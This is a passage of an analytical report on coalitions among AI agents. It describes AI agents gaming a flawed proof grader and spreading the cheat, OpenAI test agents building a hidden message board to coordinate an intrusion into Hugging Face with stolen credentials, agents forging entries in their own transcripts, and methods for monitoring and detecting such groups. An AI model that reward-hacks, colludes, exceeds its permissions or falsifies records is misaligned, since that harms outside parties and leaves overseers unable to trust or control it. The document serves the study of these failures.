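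The swarm's pace roughly doubled, from 0.65 accepted proofs a minute to 1.26. That alone would not have been alarming, because a group can speed up as it learns. The problems it was solving were a stronger clue, because an honest group should slow down as the easy problems run out and is very unlikely to settle several open conjectures in so short a time.

### How the library spread the method

The platform automatically copied every accepted proof into the library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts that agents looking there for good technique found the false proofs. They worked out how these got past the grader and wrote the method into their own reference files. Agents also shared the method by private message, according to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026).

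The designers meant the library to store useful examples for a group of equals. It became a centre of influence because one accepted file could reach 99 other agents without its author writing to any of them. A graph would have to treat each file as a node, linked to the agents that wrote or opened it, to capture prover-theta's influence. An investigator could then check whether an agent had opened a false proof, or received the method in a message, before it first cheated.

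The grader was a bottleneck because it alone determined what went into the library. Because of its flaw, false proofs earned credit and also became examples for the rest of the swarm to follow.

A false proof in the library showed other agents a method that worked and suggested that the organisers tolerated it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tried to separate these two influences using coding problems that no honest program could pass. In live teams, agents that saw an accepted cheat nearly always cheated too, but a problem that tempted one agent probably also tempted its teammates. When Vaid planted the cheats, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

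Approval clearly made agents more likely to copy a cheat. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, most likely because it showed them how to pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw these cheats cheated anyway.

### Four roles read from the logs

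The researchers identified the agents' roles by going through the logs, as Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports. They sorted the agents by what each had done:

| Role | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and in many cases warned others or complained |
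| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The 14% in The Next Web's title counts the exploiters and converts together. It makes the swarm look more honest than it was, because most agents did not know they could cheat. Of the 38 that did know, 14 (37%) used the flaw. The share of unaware agents depends on how long the problems lasted. If 340 problems had been left instead of 34, more agents would have had time to notice the flaw, and any of the other three groups could have grown.

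The boundaries between the roles are not sharp. Infobae describes the 24% as agents that declined to use the flaw and in some cases reported it, so the group may include some that declined quietly. Clark names two agents that cheated and also sent the organisers proposals for fixing the grader. An agent that spotted a false proof but didn't mention it would probably have been counted as unaware. Having independent judges sort the same logs would show how much the labels depend on the reader. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) did this in a different experiment on cheating, with two AI judges and a human who checked a sample.

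Competition seems to have led the converts to cheat. Each problem closed for good once the grader accepted an answer, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to another agent that quickly submitted a false one. One agent, prover-mu, at first took the warning about credit seriously. After seeing false proofs accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another, prover-nu, tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but gave up after they had taken problems from it.

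Prover-beta also lost a difficult problem, found the false proofs in the library and became one of the loudest objectors. So two copies of one model had similar experiences and reacted in opposite ways. The difference may have come from their personas, the files each had read, or chance in how the model generates text. To help separate these explanations, researchers could restart each agent many times from just before it learned of the false proofs, swapping the personas in half of the restarts.

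### Two camps, but perhaps not two coalitions

The roles don't show which agents were tied to one another. The exploiters had some ties because they shared working templates, but they were also rivals, since only the first to submit got credit for a problem. An exploiter that passed on the method helped a competitor take the next problem.

It is harder to tell whether the objectors were allied. Prover-beta wrote to three peers that they had "been swindled". Prover-rho tested the flaw privately, declined to use it and warned everyone on the public board. But prover-beta declared its boycott in its own research journal, and prover-rho left the run on its own. Two dozen agents that each refuse to cheat may be no more allied than the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name. It would be better evidence of a coalition if agents changed course after a message from another objector, for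 instance by joining its boycott. The logs should contain enough to check this, since the messages have senders and times.

### What the shares can and cannot tell

The timeline and its numbers come from what tbreak calls the first documented run. Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the split recurred in independent runs, though neither gives the shares. The recurrence makes a fluke unlikely, but 9%, 5%, 24% and 62% still aren't reliable estimates for the next swarm, because the 100 agents were not independent observations. They read one another's files, and almost everything after 12:15 followed from one agent's discovery. If prover-theta had made that discovery at 11:30, with more of the problems still open, the same agents might have divided quite differently.

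All of the agents also ran the same model, and models differ widely in how they treat a rule like this. Ozer and colleagues put agents running seven different models in teams and gave them coding tasks that had no honest solution. A scripted teammate admitted to cheating, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
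|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A swarm of agents from the top or bottom rows would have little reason to split. The DeepSeek agents are most likely to form opposing camps, because their behaviour depended so much on what a teammate had told them. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the teammate's message, because they submitted as soon as their tests passed.

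The study therefore gives good evidence that a population of near-identical agents can divide over a rule without human prompting. Measuring how much of the cheating the library caused would require comparisons with swarms whose accepted proofs stayed private, and with swarms whose agents could not send private messages.

### Objectors without any power

The objectors outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14 but still lost every problem. According to Kumari, they could not remove a false proof from the library, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They filed bug reports and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats, but nobody read the reports until the run was over. Several agents also proposed sound repairs to the grader but had no way to make them.

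The objectors' protests may even have helped the cheats, because when agents race to solve a fixed number of problems, an honest agent that boycotts the work or quits leaves more problems for the others. The warnings also came late. Prover-rho posted on the public board that all the problems had already been solved by cheating.

Late objections may also fail because the cheat has already been accepted. Vaid found that after one warning from an honest agent, only 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without any label, but 82% did when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In the DeepMind library, every false proof had been accepted before anyone could object to it. Vaid suggests that this is one reason the protest failed, which is fair, although Vaid's agents were writing code and mostly ran a different model.

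Paglieri and colleagues attribute the failure to the institutions around the agents, because the agents were willing to object but had no procedure for acting on an objection. This explanation seems right but incomplete, since any procedure would have had to work within 27 minutes, and 62 of the 100 agents would have had no information about the case.

### Open channels or restricted ones

Paglieri and colleagues oppose stopping agents from communicating as a remedy. In passages quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and that designers should offer attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. They add that the channels that carried the exploit also let honest agents discover it and warn others.

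Recent incidents support the first part of this argument, that a ban on communication may well fail. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the web but not write on it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left about 18,000 messages there, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents also worked together in the Hugging Face incident. It is less clear that a legitimate channel would have kept these agents from building a hidden one. The DeepMind swarm had good channels, but it also used a different model on a different task, and its agents could spread the method openly without anyone stopping them.

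Vaid's results are a problem for the second part of the argument. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, the cheating rate was 30% if the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. Warnings helped, but in large teams whose shared record was empty, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. In this setting, an open channel with honest warnings was still worse than no shared work at all. However, the experiment doesn't test the danger that most worries Paglieri and colleagues, because Vaid's agents could not build a channel of their own.

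The DeepMind run did not test monitored channels either, because nobody was watching while it happened. Ozer and colleagues came closer by telling half of their teams that a human auditor would review the chat, though such a notice is no substitute for a person who reads the messages and acts on them. The instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks, but 6.3% of the agents that knew about the auditor did so, against 3.2% of the others. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so a few agents may have seen the auditor as somebody to report to. Knowing about the auditor made little difference to how many agents reported a cheating teammate in their final report (31% against 29%). The choice of model mattered far more. The Claude agents reported the teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, and agents running the other models did so in at most 20%.

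The dispute becomes easier to settle if we consider each channel separately. The board and the private messages carried talk, which agents could believe or not. The library instantly published finished work with the grader's approval attached. A designer could leave the board and messages open but hold back each accepted proof until it passed a stricter check. Vaid similarly recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Paglieri and colleagues reply to such proposals that better checking alone leads to an endless chase in which the cheats have the advantage of speed. That is a reason to do more than fix the grader, but it isn't much of an argument against delaying publication, which reduces that advantage.

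They would also let the agents govern the library themselves, with penalties that rise with each offence and a way to settle disputes. This approach comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. It might have worked with this swarm, since most of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it. If the agents ran on a model that nearly always cheats, the cheats would hold the same powers. Agents can also punish the wrong party. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a simulation by the start-up Emergence in which agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. It would be safer to start by letting agents freeze a suspicious file until a person has looked at it, because a mistaken freeze only causes a delay.

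## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together

The DeepMind agents' designers gave them a board and a library. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to have no contact with each other set up their own message board, and hundreds of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

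### Separate sandboxes with one shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in parallel, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The planned graph had no edges between agents.

But every sandbox fetched its software packages from the same internal store, where agents could see what others were fetching and create entries whose names others could read. Agents could therefore communicate through the store, although OpenAI had provided it only to supply software.

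By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Testers rely on parallel runs being independent, partly so that one agent's lucky find doesn't reach the rest. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a working password. If the agents are isolated, one or two of them will probably find one. If they share a board, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find a password and all 1,200 will have it. In the incident, a single agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July and immediately posted them. Sharing also spoils the measurement, because an agent that passes with help hasn't shown that it could pass alone.

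### How the agents found one another

The main board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, asked for help. It had concluded that the task could not be solved in the intended way. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it created an entry there asking for ideas. Other agents found the entry while looking for ways around their own tasks, and answered. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

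PHASEONE10841 didn't realise that it had started this. It thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It was partly right, because other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier.

Most of the agents that joined were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

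Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, and that this may have made the agent easier for other members to influence. The board's members were therefore not a representative sample of the agents under test.

### Coordinators that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It also took the name PHASEONE. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research.

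The successor organised a search for ways to fool the program that scored the test. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to the successor.

The coordinator's share of all assignments was about 20% on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, so it was still not a hub like agent E in the earlier example. The board was the bottleneck because most of the agents' communication went through it. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, directed it and sorted participants into "lanes". The earlier coordinator sent some assignments but seemed to disengage when the attack didn't help its own project.

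None of these agents had any authority from OpenAI. The successor had inherited notes, a large budget and a plan, and the others were willing to take work from it. One agent was asked to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own attempt at the test, and it reasoned, "We should obey collective". When it later tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could own a shared file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and then replaced the file. When the owner returned, it accepted the replacement. But the rules didn't always work. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated silence as permission.

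On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A signature can show that two messages came from the same agent, but an agent's authority on the board still depended on what the others would accept.

Some of the research required agents to give up their own chance of passing. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. At least one volunteered with a very large budget left, after other agents urged it to. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no clear free-riding. These ties therefore differed from the alliance over the processor queue, where two agents exchanged promotions.

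All this effort rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers it required. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents on the board passed the belief on to newcomers and warned some of them not to look at the answers. The group had hundreds of members, but its size did not help it correct an error that so many of them shared.

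The group was a coalition because its members worked with one another and had no comparable ties to the tens of thousands of agents outside it. Its members were also colluding, since they knew they were breaking the rules of the test. Agents with identical tasks also formed smaller coalitions within the group.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply. Many ordinary members had stopped too, so the fall doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. Another agent, CDA23, was coordinating work the next day, which suggests that the role could be refilled.

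### Why agents joined, and what the others did

On the morning of 11 July, one agent confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

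That agent used its peers' conduct as a justification, but few agents gave their peers as a reason for joining. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
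| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents apparently expected to gain something themselves, and the presence of other agents may have weakened their objections. But the investigators did not check the labels closely, and an agent's stated reason may not be its actual reason.

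The sudden rise looks like imitation, but hundreds of similar agents with the same goal might also react the same way to the same news. A replication in a sealed environment could distinguish these explanations. Some agents would see only the discovery, while others would also see how many peers had acted on it. Any difference in how many joined would measure peer influence.

About 500 agents did not join the attack. At most 53 of them were among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it. Most of the other 450 or so had probably stopped running before the attack began or arrived late, so the 500 should not be counted as objectors.

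Clear refusals were rare. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and kept away from it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. An agent called 38148C, apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the idea. Members of the group could restrain one another, but they still accepted actions far beyond what OpenAI had allowed.

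No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it, and none of them tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

In the DeepMind swarm, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and many protested. Those agents had a tool for complaints and, unlike the OpenAI agents, didn't have to look for a forbidden channel to meet each other. Anderson suggests that nobody reported the OpenAI group perhaps because only agents willing to look for such a channel joined it. The transcripts come only from agents that had contact with the board or the attack, so we can't tell from them how many others noticed an opportunity to cheat and didn't take it.

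### What one transcript leaves out

A person reading almost any of these transcripts would have seen that something was wrong. The agents wrote openly about their excitement at finding one another. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight about its own product, but it is plausible because the agents were so explicit.

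The same reader would have learned little about the group. One transcript might show an agent accepting an assignment, but not that the assignment began with a coordinator two steps away, or that dozens of other agents were doing related work. The messages were also terse and hard to understand without knowing what the sender and recipient had seen.

The investigators ran into this problem themselves. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could identify the writer of only three. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name.

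By then OpenAI had given them a much larger set of transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, they could match 93 of 100 sampled messages to the action that posted them, and follow an assignment from one agent to the next. Choosing transcripts by how suspicious each one looks can leave out the agents that connect the others, so an investigator looking for a group should collect the transcripts of every agent that used the shared channel.

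### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries, where the recorded output of a command differs from what the command would have produced. The agents were developing ways to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer, and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. All the false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed a case they already knew about and more careful forgeries would be harder to find.

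OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may describe different logs or different runs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, so they could not address the difference.

We therefore can't assume a transcript is accurate without checking it. Evidence about which agents worked together is easier to check, because each message appears on the board, in the sender's transcript and often in the transcript of an agent that read it. Someone who altered only one of these copies would leave a mismatch with the others.

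The comparison is strongest when the agents can't alter the records. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the store, so the board wasn't fully protected from them. Wijk and colleagues saw several failed attempts to change or delete messages and think it unlikely that the agents altered the board much. OpenAI and Hugging Face finally tied the agents to the attack by comparing what each had found. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

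### A board that came back

Agents had shared message boards before the one in July. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began leaving notes too. Later that month, an internal team saw agents using the store to communicate. On 27 June, security staff linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents that had improvised a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

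The agents' traffic then overloaded the store, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased every message. Anderson says that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it. But OpenAI says that some of its staff had seen the board, though the leaders responsible for the response did not know of it or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

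Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had formed a group again and were communicating through the store. The rebuild had served as an unplanned perturbation test, because it removed the old messages and closed some weaknesses but left the models, the impossible tasks and the shared store in place. The group's return can't have depended on the old messages. It may have depended on habits learned in training, because OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents were using the earlier boards.

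The group's customs could also outlast its members. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing messages too. When OpenAI shut the network down on 20 July, it disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages.

Agents from different test runs can also find one another on the public internet. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. According to Anderson, they also used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. It still shows that separate runs are not independent if one agent can leave something for another to find.

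### Training agents to work for other agents

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to the way it trains agents to collaborate. It gives them a tool that lets one agent start and orchestrate several subagents. OpenAI believes that agents learned from this that working with others helps, and then did so even without the tool. In rare cases they used improvised channels during training, and the training rewarded them for it. In one of the training runs for the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

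This could explain why the agents obeyed each other as well as why they made contact. An agent trained to carry out an orchestrator's assignments may treat a stranger's assignment on a message board as legitimate. Anderson adds that Anthropic is probably doing similar training, which would fit the Mythos 5 case, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because agents changed in many ways during those training runs, and cheating increased too. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and then give both the same impossible tasks and shared store.

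About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither report gives the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI had launched, so the 95% figure doesn't show whether agents running the research model were more likely to join.

The other proposed causes are compatible with this one. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help, persistence and large budgets gave them time, and the shared store let them contact each other. Better isolation would have stopped this board regardless of what the agents had learned in training.

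OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. Anderson notes that these included monitoring systems. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI doesn't report whether they were also less likely to communicate or take orders from one another, so the incident doesn't show how readily agents in ordinary use would form such a group.

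### How far the inquiry could go

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's explanation, which is based on collaboration training, has not been independently checked. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

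Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they worry that it made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it.

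These problems most affect the findings on the coordinator's share of assignments and the reasons for joining, which depend much more on the model's judgement than the other findings do. Having people and another developer's model classify the same random sample of messages would show how far those figures can be trusted. The board's existence and the wording of individual messages are well established, because the investigators read many of the messages themselves.

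## Finding coalitions in agents' internal states

The OpenAI agents wrote their assignments on a message board, so investigators could find the group by reading it. Agents that hide their messages, or that would support one another but haven't yet had occasion to, leave much less to read. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for such groups in the agents' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. They define a coalition as a group of agents whose hidden states have stronger statistical dependencies with one another than with those of agents outside the group. The method needs no examples of collusion to learn from.

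### From hidden states to a graph

The method runs the agents many times and saves every agent's hidden state from each run. In the experiments with small trained agents, Berg and colleagues used 150 runs for each measurement. For each pair of agents, the method takes a random sample of neurons from both, sorts each neuron's values into eight bins, and estimates the mutual information between one agent's neurons and the other's. The average of these estimates becomes the weight of the edge between the two agents.

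Suppose the program finds 0.4 bits between A and B and between C and D, and 0.1 bits for the other four pairs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The groups are obvious here, but real tables are noisy, and the number of two-way splits to search grows quickly with the number of agents. There are 7 splits for four agents, 2,047 for twelve, and more than 67 million for 27.

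### Splitting the graph in two

Berg and colleagues avoid this search with a standard tool from graph theory, the normalised Laplacian. Let Mij be the weight between agents i and j, and let di be the sum of agent i's row. The Laplacian is a new table with 1 on the diagonal and −Mij/√(di × dj) everywhere else. This division stops an agent with strong ties to everyone from dominating the result. In the example, every row adds up to 0.6, so the entry is −0.4/0.6 ≈ −0.667 for AB and CD, and −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.167 for the other pairs.

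An eigenvector of such a table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Take the list (1, 1, −1, −1), with one number per agent. Multiplying it by A's row gives 1 − 0.667 + 0.167 + 0.167, which is 0.667. B's row gives the same, and the rows for C and D give −0.667. Each number has been multiplied by 0.667, so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.667. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the remaining two here are both 1.667. The method splits the agents by their signs in the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is the list above, so A and B go in one group and C and D in the other.

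The second eigenvalue is 0 only if the graph is disconnected, a standard result that *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on conscious experience, restates. A low value therefore means that only weak links hold the graph together. Some evidence also suggests that a split of this kind finds the weakest boundary. *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) tested a closely related method on simulated brain networks. The method found the exact boundary in networks of 14 to 16 nodes and came close in networks of 50 to 300 nodes that the researchers had cut in half themselves.

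Φ is the share of the total weight that crosses the split. In the example, the four crossing edges carry 0.4 out of 1.2, so Φ is 0.333. R is the average weight within the two sides divided by the average weight across them, here 0.4/0.1, or 4. A clear split gives a low Φ and a high R.

If all six weights were equal, R would be 1. Φ would be 4/6, or 0.667, for a split into two pairs, but 0.5 for a split that separated one agent from the other three. Noise would decide which split the method produced, because the second eigenvalue would be 1.333 and every list of numbers adding up to zero would be an eigenvector for it. With equal weights, Φ also depends on the number of agents, and for twelve agents split evenly it is 0.545. R is therefore easier to compare between groups.

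Bailey and Schneider (2026) ran into this problem in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, which introduced Φ, intended to measure how far a system resists division. When 50 simulated oscillators moved in perfect synchrony, Φ fluctuated because many splits were about equally good. When the oscillators were unconnected, Φ settled at a moderate level instead of falling to zero. Bailey and Schneider attributed this to short records, coarse bins and chance alignments.

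Limited data raises the estimates for language models and small agents too. With b well-filled bins and N runs, two unrelated neurons will appear to share roughly (b − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits of mutual information, which is 0.24 bits for 8 bins and 150 runs. Adding that amount to every pair in the example would lower R from 4 to 1.9 and raise Φ from 0.33 to 0.52. A tester can estimate this bias by pairing one agent's state in each run with another agent's state from a different run. This removes any real dependence, so the tester can subtract whatever mutual information remains from the original estimate.

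### Twelve agents with planted groups

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on groups they had set up themselves. They divided twelve small networks into three groups of four, each containing two closer pairs. The networks learned by trial and error to choose the same action as the rest of their group. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points. By the 5,000th episode, all members of a group chose the same action more than 95% of the time.

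A single cut can separate only one of the three groups from the other two. After 20,000 episodes, the cut separated one group cleanly in four of the five repeats and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Only 3 of the 2,047 possible cuts are clean, so luck can't explain this result.

Cutting again within each side recovered all six pairs in every repeat. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A pair counts as recovered if its two members end up on the same side, so a cut that divided the remaining eight agents into their two groups of four would recover four pairs without separating the two pairs in either group. The result is also hard to reconcile with the misplaced agent, which the first cut had already separated from its partner. That pair could have been recovered only if the second cut started from the planted groups instead of the ones the method had found, and an observer who didn't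 know the planted groups couldn't do that.

In another experiment, two agents swapped groups at episode 10,000 of 25,000. Their average reward dipped briefly, then returned to its old level. In all five repeats, each of the two agents came to share more information with its new group than with its old one, and the method found the new groups and pairs.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can track a reorganisation that behaviour doesn't reveal, but the behaviour they refer to is the average reward. A log of which agents chose the same action would very probably have shown the exchange, because the two agents had learned to match their new groups.

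### Agreement without a tie

Copies of one model can agree closely without being allied, so a useful method must not count agreement alone as a coalition. Berg and colleagues built a control to test for this error. They again used twelve agents in three groups, but each agent learned alone. Each group had its own fixed random rule for turning eight numbers into one of four answers, and every agent in the group learned to imitate that rule. The agents never exchanged messages, shared parameters or received a reward that depended on another agent. When given the same input, members of a group still agreed 98.4% of the time.

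To measure the hidden states, the researchers gave each agent its own random input. R was 1.01, and the cut isolated none of the three groups. When they gave all the agents the same inputs, the groups reappeared in the mutual information table, even though no two agents were tied to each other in this case either.

Two ordinary clustering methods, applied to the agents' answers, sorted the agents perfectly into three groups. An observer who took those groups for coalitions would have raised a false alarm. Berg and colleagues compare the methods using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the planted groups and about 0 for a random one. Clustering by answers scored 1.00, and the split based on hidden states scored 0.22. If that split was a single cut, the comparison exaggerates the contrast, because one cut can't separate three groups and even a clean one would have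 scored only 0.52.

It is also unclear how high R has to be before a tester should report a coalition. Even in pure noise, a cut always produces two sides, and R tends to be slightly above 1 because the cut is chosen to fall along a weak boundary. The threshold should come from repeatedly mismatching the runs in the same data and computing R with a new cut each time. If R for the real data is higher than in 99% of the mismatched versions, noise is an unlikely explanation.

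### A shared target or a tie?

The control had to give an R close to 1 because each agent's hidden state depended only on its own random input. If the inputs are independent and the agents can't communicate, their hidden states are independent too, whatever the agents have learned. So the control shows that the estimate doesn't find groups in noise, and that a shared input alone can produce convincing groups. It doesn't show that the method would find a real coalition under the same conditions.

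The false groups cast doubt on the planted ones, because agents in the same planted group received the same target as input. Suppose there were four equally likely targets and each agent's hidden state recorded its target exactly. The mutual information between the hidden states of any two agents in a group would then be 2 bits, even if the agents had learned separately and never interacted. If the tester looked only at runs with one particular target, it would drop to 0. To count as coupling between agents, mutual information must remain when the target is held fixed.

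Shared rewards connected the planted agents during training, which may have made their hidden states more alike. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the target. One check is to give the planted agents independent inputs, as in the control. If the agents can't exchange anything during a run, the groups must disappear with those inputs, which would mean the method had detected agents with a common input.

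The same question applies when agents exchange groups. If an agent's target changes along with its group, its mutual information with the new group should rise at once, before it has learned anything, whereas a learned tie would take many episodes to build up. Researchers could tell whether a rise comes from the new target or from a learned tie by stopping all learning at the moment of the exchange and then measuring the mutual information.

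Common inputs cause a similar problem in studies of language-model agents. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared an agent's hidden states across separate runs on the same question. The agent behaved more consistently on questions where these states were more similar, but evidence shared between the runs explained much of this association.

Controlling for inputs is harder when agents communicate, because one agent's message becomes part of another's input. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) tries to isolate the coupling that communication causes between language models, and reports that it depends entirely on the current prompt's contents. Replacing the whole prompt with random text would therefore remove the coupling along with the confound. A tester should instead vary the task material independently for each agent and keep the messages between them. Output format and reasoning settings also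 matter, since *BOUNDARY_SYNC* attributes a near-zero result for DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly to a rigid output format and disabled reasoning.

### Four names in one text

Berg and colleagues then applied the method to a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than to a group of language-model agents. They gave the model short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden state at each name as if it belonged to an agent. Each test used 200 versions of the text, with the names shuffled among the roles, and the researchers repeated every test five times.

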